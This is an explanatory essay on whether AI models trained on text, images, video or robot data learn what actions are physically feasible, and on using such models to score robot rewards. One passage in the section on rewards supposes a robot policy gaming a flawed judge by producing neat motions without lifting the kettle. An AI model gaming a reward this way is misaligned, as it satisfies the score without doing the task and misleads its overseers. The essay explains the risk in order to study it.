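# Whether training on images, video and robot action teaches AI models what is physically feasible

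## What plausibility and feasibility mean, and what a reward needs

An action is physically feasible when a particular body in a particular physical situation can carry it out and achieve the intended goal. Robots increasingly rely on AI models trained on text, images, video and recorded robot motion to choose actions and score the results. Many of the patterns these models learn reflect what people usually say or film, and researchers disagree about whether the models also learn which actions would work. This matters because developers now use the models' scores to train robots, and a robot trained on wrong scores learns the wrong behaviour.

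### Two different probabilities

Plausibility is how likely or sensible a description or video of an action seems, judged from patterns in past data. For a sentence, a language model provides a direct measure, the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each word given the words before it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "using a fork" is more plausible than "eating a fork".

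What is likely and what is possible can differ, although they happen to agree in the fork example. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. Snow would cool the drink, but people rarely use it. In tests on language models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, a direction extracted from a model's internal activations often predicted a sentence's category better than the probability the model assigned to the sentence. A text model may therefore represent more about what is possible than its probabilities show, although these tests cover kinds of events rather than particular physical situations.

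Feasibility is the probability of success given the physical state *s*, the action *a* and the body *b*, written F(*s*, *a*, *b*). The state includes mass and friction, which a camera may not show. The action is the motion itself, including its forces and timing, so one verbal description can cover many actions. A model may have to estimate F from past data, but F is not defined by those data, so an estimate that fits them can still be wrong.

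An early robot system, SayCan, kept the two quantities apart explicitly. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, start from a user who has spilled a drink and a language model that suggests a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable, and useless if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot operate one. SayCan therefore scores each of the robot's skills twice and multiplies:

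p(skill advances the instruction) ∝ p(skill succeeds from this state) × p(skill is a sensible next step)

The language model provides the last factor, and an affordance function provides the other. An affordance is an action that an object or scene makes possible for a particular agent. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty room. The value depends on the robot's trained skill, so a low value can mean that the skill is poor rather than that the action is physically impossible.

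### One kettle, two weights

Suppose a robot with a two-finger gripper receives the instruction "lift the kettle". Each finger presses on the kettle's side with force N. Friction at one contact can support at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and metal, so two contacts support at most 2μN. The kettle rises only if that is at least its weight, mg, which gives

N ≥ mg/(2μ)

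With a friction coefficient of 0.4, lifting a 1 kg kettle takes a grip force of about 12 N per finger, and lifting a 1.8 kg kettle takes about 22 N. A gripper limited to 15 N per finger lifts the first and drops the second. The difference could be 0.8 litres of water hidden by opaque steel, in which case the photograph and the sentence would be the same for both kettles.

A model that receives only the photograph and the sentence must therefore give both kettles the same score. If the two weights are equally common, its best answer is 50% each time, which is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the kettles. More training on photographs would not help, but a force reading, a short trial lift or a line of text stating the weight would.

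The other parts of F also matter. If the robot jerks the 1 kg kettle upward at 3 m/s², the required grip force rises to m(g + 3)/(2μ), about 16 N, and the kettle slips. It also slips at a gentle speed if the metal is wet and μ falls to 0.3. A 25 N gripper lifts both kettles easily. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictive models for robots, likewise lists support, collision, contact, friction and material response as the variables that determine whether an interaction can occur. It adds that a person reaching for a cup roughly anticipates its weight, mostly without picturing anything, and shapes the hand before contact.

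### What a reward is for

In reinforcement learning, a robot makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the robot's policy (the program that turns observations into actions) so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when an attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and two of them had to agree that it had succeeded. If rewards are not discounted for time, the expected reward from a given state is the probability that the skill will succeed, so a learned estimate of future reward can also serve as an affordance function.

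Supplying this number is difficult. Engineers traditionally wrote a separate reward for each task, such as a distance to the target plus a condition that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that this effort grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. Human review is also difficult, because a single experiment can produce thousands of attempts. Language and vision models already connect instructions to scenes, so one model might score any task that a person can describe. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) built a dataset and trained models for this purpose in *RoboReward*, and Liang and colleagues count 114 methods in the wider family.

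How good the score must be depends on its use. Someone choosing the best of ten recorded attempts needs only the right order, so it does no harm if the judge scores all ten too high. Training a policy against the score requires more accuracy. If the judge rewards a neat lifting motion whether or not the kettle leaves the counter, the policy will learn to make neat motions rather than to lift the kettle. Liang and colleagues make the general point that the harder a system optimizes against a reward, the more faithful the reward has to be. Every use requires discrimination, the ability to separate working actions from failing ones, which a judge lacks if it merely gives every action a low score.

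### Three judgments under one word

Writers on robotics use "feasible", "success" and "failure" for at least three different judgments.

One kind of feasibility question is whether a robot can carry out an instruction at all, judged before it moves. In terms of F, this means asking whether any available action has a good chance of success. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models decline instructions such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, smelling an orange without a smell sensor, or handing over a block without touching it. Its benchmark also includes requests that are merely ambiguous ("my favorite drink"), so the overall score reflects both physical knowledge and the handling of unclear requests. The category for physical infeasibility compares the coarse size classes of an object and the place it should go, so it would not catch a kettle that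 is too heavy for the robot to lift. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind that covers predicting whether a task is possible and asking a human for help when unsure.

Whether a particular action will work is a narrower question than whether the instruction is feasible. Squeezing the 1.8 kg kettle at 15 N fails, but the instruction is still feasible because the same gripper might hook a finger under the handle and lift it. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) test how well models judge particular actions, using pairs of action sequences that begin from the same situation. One sequence succeeds, and the other is altered, for example with too weak a grip or an early release, and executed to confirm that it fails. The researchers subtract the model's predicted value for the failing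 sequence from its value for the working one and average over all pairs. A gap near zero means that the model is not separating working sequences from failing ones, whether it rates both high or both low. Similarly, Wang and colleagues call a model "controllable" only if its predictions change correctly with the action.

*CWM* (2026), a study of agents in text-based simulations, covers the related question of which available actions an agent can execute in the current state. Being able to execute an action is a weaker condition than succeeding at it, since a gripper can close on the heavy kettle and pull without moving it.

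Success detection means judging, after an attempt is over, whether it worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests only this judgment. The model receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt, then decides whether it succeeded. The benchmark excludes plans that were inappropriate from the start. The model doesn't have to predict any physics, because the kettle has already risen or slipped, but the evidence can be subtle, as when a peg stops just short of full insertion or a gripper looks closed but never made contact. Some monitors instead forecast failure while the robot is still moving.

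A model can do well on one of these judgments and badly on the others, so a result means little without knowing which one the experiment measured. When a robot learns from real attempts, the reward usually needs only success detection. The reward also depends on accurately predicting what an action would do when a model generates the attempts. Xu and colleagues note that developers use video-prediction models to evaluate policies, choose actions and generate practice data without running the robot. If such a model shows a kettle rising when the grip would really slip, even a perfect judge of the video will reward an action that would fail.

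### The models in question

Five kinds of model recur in the debate:

- A text-only language model takes in text and returns text, with a probability for each possible continuation.
- A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images or video along with text and answers in text; *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, mentions finding an object from a spatial description and estimating its distance from other objects.
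- A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images, the robot's sense of its own position and an instruction into motor commands.
- An embodied-reasoning model is a VLM specialised in space, robot tasks and whether a task has succeeded. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text as such a model's only output, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it planning and tracking progress while a VLA moves the robot.
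- A video world model predicts future frames, or compressed representations of them, from the current view and an action or instruction; a world-action model predicts the video and the robot's actions jointly.

Only some of these outputs are judgments. A VLA outputs motion, which doesn't show that the model has judged the instruction feasible. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in simulation, and the robot started moving in every episode. With two of the six, both versions of Nvidia's GR00T model, the robot also moved when the instruction described an impossible action, and in 61 to 73% of those episodes it completed a task that nobody had requested. A video world model outputs a prediction, and a person or another model still has to judge whether it shows success.

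### Three views, and where they part

According to one view, text cannot supply knowledge of feasibility. Ahn and colleagues give the reason that language models do not observe how what they generate affects any physical process. The view draws on an older idea about meaning, which Kennington (2026) introduces with the word "red" in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. People learn the word from red things, and a definition in terms of wavelengths cannot replace those examples. On this account, a text-only model lacks grounding, the link between its internal symbols and the things they stand for.

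The opposing view is that language models need neither senses nor a body. Distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning lies in its patterns of use with other words, supports this view. Textbooks contain the friction law, and a model given the kettle's mass, the friction coefficient and the grip limit as text has everything it needs for the calculation. A robot's physical limits can also be given as text. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes training models to reason about the safety constraints that a particular robot's system instructions spell out.

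Others expect models to learn what is physically feasible from large amounts of video and robot data. Video shows objects slipping and tipping, and robot recordings add the commands that preceded those movements. Supporters disagree about how much robot data is necessary. Wang and colleagues cite the WoW project, whose developers argue that passive observation alone can limit physical understanding and therefore train on large amounts of robot interaction.

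Much of the disagreement is about whether models lack general physical knowledge or facts about the particular scene. A model that has learned the friction law but lacks the kettle's mass makes the same kind of error as a model that has neither, and only an experiment that supplies the mass can distinguish the two. People also disagree about how much of the relevant physics can be put into words. Mass is easy to state, but the way a cloth bunches under a fingertip may be hard to describe.

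Even if watching and acting can teach a model what is feasible, it is unclear which experience it needs. Xu and colleagues observe that a model which has seen only one action per situation can fit its outcome without learning what any other action would have done. A model trained on a million successful lifts might therefore learn what lifting looks like but not what happens when the grip is too weak. A model that has learned what is feasible may also still provide a poor reward. Lepori and colleagues found distinctions in the activations that were less clear in sentence probabilities, and a robot trained on a model's scores receives only those scores, not the activations.

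## The view that text cannot teach what is physically possible

Critics of learning from text argue that a model trained only on words has nothing to connect them to, and so cannot learn what they mean. They also argue that people leave much of what they know about objects unwritten. Writers often conflate these two arguments, although a robot's reward depends only on whether the model's judgments are right.

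### Words explained by more words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already had a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a computer which manipulates symbols purely by their shape faces the same task. In his view, the computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

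Harnad requires sensory experience for only some words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can identify a zebra the first time they see one, using only the description "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the words that describe it. On this theory, language can pass on a great deal of knowledge once some words are connected to things, but text alone cannot make those first connections.

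Harnad was writing about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules. He treated neural networks separately and proposed them as the mechanism that could connect names to sensory input. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a similar problem arises for modern language models trained only on text, because they receive no sensory input.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. They argue that a model that learns by predicting text receives examples of *e* but never of *i*, however much text it is trained on.

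Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus becomes good at predicting replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only send back a stock compliment because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

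Bender and Koller use the octopus story to argue that a system trained only on text will perform badly, as well as fail to learn meaning. They argue that people constantly find new things to say about a changing world, so a system that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a model cannot use patterns in text to give good answers to questions nobody has asked before.

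In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown a program running. They argue that it could not execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret those tests could learn some meaning, but they counted the tests as partial grounding rather than pure form. Ordinary writing contains something similar when a person describes trying a repair and says whether it worked. If such reports also count as partial grounding, the argument applies to few real collections of text.

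### What people leave unwritten

Even a model that made full use of people's reports would have only the ones they bothered to write. Researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, cite Gordon and Van Durme (2013) for the observation that people seldom mention what they can see because anyone else can see it too. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, likewise name perception as the main source of the bias, since speakers assume their listeners see and hear the same things.

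Suppose people lift a thousand kettles and drop ten, and they describe 1% of the successful lifts and half of the drops in writing. The written record then holds about ten successes and five drops, so anyone who treated it as a fair sample would conclude that people drop kettles a third of the time, when the true rate is 1%. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how often people leave each outcome out, which the record doesn't include. The record probably also omits how hard people gripped the handles.

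Bisk and colleagues sort learners into five levels by what they have been exposed to: a curated collection of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. They expect learners at each level to be unable to answer some questions. A learner trained on internet text may pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how firm or rough each one is. One that also watched video might notice that an orange squashes more easily, but misjudge how much force is needed because people handle baseballs so roughly. It probably couldn't tell whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. They write that much human knowledge of the physical world is intuitive and "possibly incommunicable by language".

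These examples describe different kinds of gap. Anyone who has thrown both plates can describe the result in a sentence, so the frisbee question shows at most that such sentences are rare. Another of their questions, whether "this car" will fit through "that tunnel", is about one particular scene. No amount of general text could contain the answer, but two measurements would settle it. Knowledge that nobody could put into words would be a more serious obstacle, but Bisk and colleagues suggest that it exists without demonstrating it.

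### Stuffing a sweater with leaves or with water

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson (2000) had already tried to measure the gap by comparing people with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early method for extracting word meanings from text. LSA's developers, Landauer and Dumais, had suggested that people could infer most of what words refer to from experience with words alone.

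LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each passage. The table in this experiment covered 92,409 terms and 37,651 passages. LSA takes logarithms of the counts and then compresses the table, leaving each word with a vector of at most 419 numbers. Words that occur in similar passages end up with similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

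In the first experiment, 24 students read 18 short scenarios. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. In another, Erik has been wading barefoot and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or a towel. Glenberg and Robertson called the leaves and the shirt "afforded" uses, because the object allows the action, and called the water and the glasses "nonafforded". They worded the sentences so that both versions had almost the same LSA similarity to the opening of the story. The students rated how sensible each sentence was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

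The second experiment, with 40 students and 17 scenarios, used each object in both a sensible and a nonsensical role, in case glasses and matchbooks were just odd things to mention. For example, it makes sense for Kate to reach up with her broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, but not a floor tile. When she kneels to scrape up beer stains, the reverse is true.

The third experiment gave 42 students verbs made from nouns. "She booked the leg" is clear after a story about a table with one short leg and a pile of hardback books, but confusing after a story in which a student bangs her leg while looking for a textbook. Some of the verbs, like "booked", already had another meaning in English, and others, like "magazined", were new.

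| Comparison | LSA similarity to the story (afforded / nonafforded) | Students' sensibility rating (afforded / nonafforded) |
|---|---|---|
| Different objects, one of which works | 0.42 / 0.43 | 4.3–4.8 / 1.2–1.3 |
| Same objects in both roles | 0.31 / 0.30 | 5.3–5.9 / 2.0–2.3 |
| Existing verb in a new sense | 0.47 / 0.46 | 3.8 / 2.3 |
| Newly invented verb | 0.45 / 0.47 | 4.1 / 2.1 |

The ranges reflect whether students rated sensibility before or after rating how easily they could imagine the scene. In the verb experiment they also paraphrased each sentence. With a story that made the action workable, 96% of the paraphrases matched the intended meaning. Without such a story, only 13% matched for existing verbs and 32% for new ones. Among the sentences that made sense in their stories, those with higher LSA similarity tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of −0.55 over 18 sentences).

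To explain the results, Glenberg and Robertson propose that a reader links each phrase to an object or to a perceptual memory of one, works out what that object allows, and checks whether the possibilities combine into a doable action. In the first experiment, ratings of how easy a scene was to imagine correlated with ratings of how sensible it was at 0.90 to 0.96. This fits their theory, but students may have treated "sensible" and "easy to imagine" as nearly the same question, which makes the correlation weaker evidence.

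They also argued that no system of ungrounded symbols, however elaborate, could work out what is physically possible. Suppose a program tries to deduce whether a matchbook can shield a face from the wind. Given enough facts, it will find that matchbooks are cardboard, that recycled cardboard can become newsprint, and that newsprint can cover a face. It will therefore conclude that a matchbook would work, though people judge that it wouldn't. A program that weighs many facts at once instead of chaining them would, they thought, have another form of the same problem.

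Curt Burgess, who had helped develop a similar method called HAL, replied in the same issue with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). He objected that the experimenters gave the models no experience suited to the test, while the students already had such experience. He also objected that LSA models how people represent words, so it is wrong to test it on how they process sentences.

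The objection about processing is reasonable, because a method that averages word vectors discards word order, and its failure might come from the averaging rather than from the text. Glenberg and Robertson had anticipated this and answered that Landauer, at least, claimed that LSA could account for how word meanings combine. If the objection about experience means that the models needed experience of sweaters and wind, Burgess has conceded Glenberg and Robertson's main point, but if it means that they needed more text or a better way of using it, a later model trained only on text should pass the test.

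### What GPT-3 changed

Jones and colleagues ran that test in 2022 on the 18 scenarios from the first experiment. They used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which have about 340 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) each, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Their main measure was surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a word in its context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. A model sensitive to affordances should give "glasses" a higher surprisal than "shirt" in the story about wet feet.

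BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between afforded and nonafforded uses on any measure, but GPT-3 showed a reliable difference on both of its measures. GPT-3's result counts against the claim that text contains no usable information about affordances, and against the argument that ungrounded symbols must fail in principle. Bisk and colleagues had warned in 2020 that larger language models were bringing diminishing returns, yet in this study only GPT-3, the largest model, showed the effect.

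The researchers then tested whether GPT-3's surprisal could explain human judgments. They recruited 142 students and kept the data of 123, each of whom rated one version of every scenario. GPT-3's best measure explained 13% of the variation in the ratings. Whether a use was afforded or nonafforded explained 34%, and adding this information to GPT-3's surprisal improved the predictions. The researchers concluded that the text statistics these models had learned fell well short of explaining how affordances influence people.

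That conclusion needs some qualification in both directions. Glenberg and Robertson wrote the scenarios to differ in exactly the way that people notice, so the 34% is a demanding standard. GPT-3 also processes text from left to right, and its best measure scored the word "shirt" before the model had reached "to dry his feet", although the opening sentence had already explained that Erik needed to get dry. Surprisal also measures plausibility, which Lepori and colleagues found can understate what a model represents. On the other hand, the stories had been public for two decades, so GPT-3's training data may have included them. When Glenberg and Jones presented the work at a workshop in 2022, someone asked whether it had, and Jones answered that there was no way to know (workshop summarised in Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*).

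This evidence is now dated. The 13% describes GPT-3, a model from 2020, which the researchers scored on single words, with no chance to reason before answering. Jones and colleagues listed the lack of a capacity for deliberate reasoning, of innate concepts and of a body among the possible causes of the shortfall, but their experiment could not tell these apart.

According to Jones and colleagues, an earlier study, Johns and Jones (2012), added perceptual norms to a text-based model. These norms are descriptions of objects' perceptible features, collected from human participants. On the same scenarios, the enriched model ranked the towel first, then the shirt, then the glasses, as humans did. The information LSA lacked therefore seems to have been perceptual. The enriched model got this information from people's descriptions, so at least this part of perceptual knowledge can reach a model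 without a camera.

### Lacking meaning and misjudging feasibility

A spreadsheet containing the grip formula for the kettle would return "no" if someone entered the figures for the heavier kettle and the weaker gripper. That answer would be correct, even though by Harnad's standard the spreadsheet's symbols have no meaning of their own, since the cell labelled "mass" is about mass only for the person reading it. But a person who has handled kettles for decades can look at the same opaque kettle and wrongly expect it to weigh 1 kg. Having symbols with their own meaning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for judging feasibility correctly.

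In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but he is surprised by how much it can do and looks for an explanation in regularities that emerge in language at very large scale. He distinguishes a test of conversation alone from a harder one, in which a machine must match a person in both conversation and physical action. A chatbot could pass the conversation test without showing whether it can act in the physical world.

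To get from missing meaning to bad judgments, the argument needs a further premise, namely that good judgments depend on information which a text-trained model cannot obtain. Reporting bias is one reason to believe this, and the possibility that some physical knowledge resists words is another. Both are claims about data, which experiments can check without settling what meaning is. (Philosophers also dispute whether text-only models lack meaning in the first place.)

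Experience of one's own actions is also a limited source of knowledge about what is physically possible. At the 2022 workshop, a participant pointed out that people can work out what would happen if the moon fell into the sun, although nobody could act on either. Millhouse and colleagues report that Glenberg suggested people reason about such cases by analogy, for example with ice in a hot drink. If analogy lets people reason about things so unlike anything they have touched, defenders of the embodied view need to explain why it could not also help a model that starts from written descriptions.

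Judging whether a shirt or glasses could dry someone's feet is a much coarser test than a robot's reward requires. The experiments also relied on students' ratings of what was sensible, not on physical trials. Students rated towels above shirts even though both would work, so their ratings mix feasibility with familiarity. A model that matched those ratings perfectly would bring the same mixture into a reward.

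The scenarios also concern kinds of object rather than particular situations. In one story, Mike covers his face with a newspaper on a freezing, windy street, but the story doesn't give the wind speed, the number of sheets or how he holds them. Wind force on a sheet grows with the square of wind speed, so a newspaper that survives a 5 m/s breeze meets 16 times the force in a 20 m/s gale. Glenberg and Robertson recognised that such details matter. They suggest that students who had seen newspapers rip in the wind found Mike's idea less sensible, and they note that Erik could dry his feet with his glasses if they were carved from sponge. A model that got all 18 scenarios right would show that it knows what shirts, leaves and newspapers are generally good for, but it would not have estimated any forces and would be no better able to tell the two kettles apart.

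## The view that language models need neither senses nor a body

Most people have never seen or touched enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others with some connection to the material. Some philosophers think a language model can learn about the world in the same way. On this view, a model trained only on text can represent kettles and friction, and a camera or robot arm helps only if it supplies information missing from the text.

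### Five meanings of "grounding"

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it stands for, such as the word "Paris" to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sensory or motor representations inside the same system, such as "football" to the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
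- Relational grounding links a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding links words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations, without explaining how any of them connects to the world. Harnad's own solution, tying symbols to sensory representations, has the same gap, because it doesn't explain what makes a pattern inside a computer a picture of a horse.

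On their account, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A representation, unlike smoke, can be mistaken because it has this function. For example, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so a cell that fires when no edge is present misrepresents the scene.

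Language models can meet the causal condition because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. The historical condition is harder, because success at predicting the next word depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers often ask the raters to prefer truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction can be enough in narrow domains. Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, appears to have developed an internal record of the board that lets it predict legal moves.

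If this is right, a model can have referential grounding without images or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body don't guarantee it. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, fails the historical condition because it was trained only on whether a picture and a caption belong together. The language model in SayCan moves a real robot, but nobody trained it on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's words refer to. They do accept that a simulated agent from Hill and colleagues (2020) has referential grounding. The agent learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax" and received rewards for picking up the right one.

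### Reference without accuracy

This theory doesn't imply that robot rewards make a model accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a state represents something. A prey animal may often detect predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, but its alarm state still represents predators. In the same way, a model could represent kettles and grip forces while being wrong about most lifts.

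The use of RLHF is also weak evidence that a model's answers have been tested against physical facts. A rater who reads that a particular gripper can lift a particular kettle can judge whether the answer sounds right, but will rarely have the equipment to test it. Unless developers check such answers against real attempts, the training favours answers that seem plausible to a reader.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model's words would be very richly linked to sights and movements, but like a language model it would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. They use the example to separate sensorimotor grounding from reference. More importantly for feasibility, they concede that the recordings would hold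 far more information than text about how the world responds to human action, and that much of this information is presumably inaccessible to language models.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) as a more interesting case than a language model connected to a robot. They argue that training a VLA preserves some internal states because those states help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result. This is clearest when the training includes the outcomes of actions. A VLA that only copies recorded demonstrations learns to match the demonstrator's commands, and success affects the training only through people's choice of which recordings to keep.

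### The same information in another format

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether a being that had never had senses could think. He finds no good reason to deny that it could do arithmetic, and he thinks that if it could also read and write, it could learn about Barack Obama or water from what others told it. He argues that a lack of senses would not rule out thought in today's language models, but he doesn't claim that they think.

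He accepts that such a being could not fully grasp "red", would lack practical knowledge such as how to ride a bicycle, and could not pick out an object as "this" by perceiving it. It could still refer to an object that another speaker had pointed out.

Chalmers then asks whether senses improve performance on tasks posed entirely in words. OpenAI tested a text-only version and an image-reading version of GPT-4 on standardised exams, and their scores were usually equal or very similar. He suggests that the small differences may come from facts that appeared in the training images but not in the text. To give both models the same information, he imagines writing out all the image data as text for the text-only model. He expects the two models to perform about equally if they are powerful enough and similar in size and architecture, because translating between the two formats would be nearly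 trivial for them.

Replacing an image with a caption would not keep the information the same. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and ten seconds of such video at 30 frames per second consists of about 276 million. A text file could list all these numbers, but ordinary writing contains nothing like such a list. The argument is therefore about format, and it does not settle whether the text that people actually write contains enough physics.

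The condition that the models be "powerful enough" is also demanding. When an image is listed row by row, two pixels that touch vertically are 1,920 numbers apart, so a weaker model might never learn that they are neighbours. Chalmers is tentatively inclined to count processing such files as a sort of sensing. If he is right, his text-only model is not entirely without senses, even though it has no camera.

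Chalmers also distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A model may know that wet metal is slippery and still be unable to adjust a grip. Chalmers thinks the gap is smaller than critics suppose, because researchers have adapted language models' internal representations to control a body with only brief further training. The gap is also less serious for a model used as a reward than for one used as a policy, since a reward model has to recognise a failing grip but not correct it. The gap would still matter if people recognise a failing grip partly through their own skill at holding things.

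### The objection that models borrow their grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question, *h*, to a set of claims about the world. On one route, the person consults reliable human writing and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a model trained on such writing and interprets its output. They call the model's answer sound if

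P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every claim in the model's answer is also one that the person could have reached by the human route. Asked what photosynthesis needs, a model that lists light and carbon dioxide is sound, although it leaves out water. If it adds soil, it has hallucinated. A refusal makes no claims, so it always counts as sound.

People also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues therefore argue that human authors connected words to things, and that the model exploits those connections. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some of a model's internal states track features of the world, those states do so only through people who had already made the connection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

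Coelho Mollo and Millière had already accepted that the connection between a model's words and the world depends on people. They reply that people's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people, and are still about uranium. Much of this dispute is over whether the model or people should get credit for the meaning, and testing the model's answers cannot settle that.

Floridi and colleagues extend their objection to robots and models with cameras, arguing that these systems process digital representations and lack human experience. But when a force sensor registers the weight of a kettle, no human author supplied that fact, so it isn't "borrowed". The objection then depends on the claim that grounding requires experience, but a reward can be accurate even if the system has no experience.

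Their standard of success also fits robot rewards poorly. It compares a model with what a person could learn from written sources, which don't record how much water is in a particular kettle. A judge that always refused to answer would be perfectly sound by this standard, but a robot could learn nothing from that judge.

### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable

Experiments can test whether text contains the information needed to tell unusual events from impossible ones. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases such as "baking a cake inside" and gave each one four endings. They asked 149 people to sort the completed phrases into four categories, using the word "nonsense" for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

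| Category | Ending | Responses matching the researchers' category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People usually told impossible events from inconceivable ones, but the likelihood ratings for the two were statistically indistinguishable. People therefore seem to use something other than likelihood to tell these events apart. An inconceivable event may be like a type error in a computer program, such as a request for the square root of "dog".

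The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending in five language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. The differences remained after they accounted for how common each ending was. A baseline that counted word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did not separate the four categories. The language models had therefore learned more from text than which words tend to occur together.

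To judge feasibility, a model must distinguish the improbable, such as baking a cake in an airfryer, from the impossible, such as baking one in a freezer. When Hu and colleagues examined one model at ten points during its training, this distinction appeared later than the others. A difference in average probability also doesn't provide a cutoff that works for every sentence. A reward based on sentence probability could score a robot's odd but effective way of lifting a kettle below a familiar method that fails.

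Lepori and colleagues looked for the same categories inside the models and found directions in the activations that often distinguished them better than sentence probability did. To get each direction, they took pairs of sentences, one from each of two categories, and recorded the model's activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then classified a new pair by which sentence lay further along the direction.

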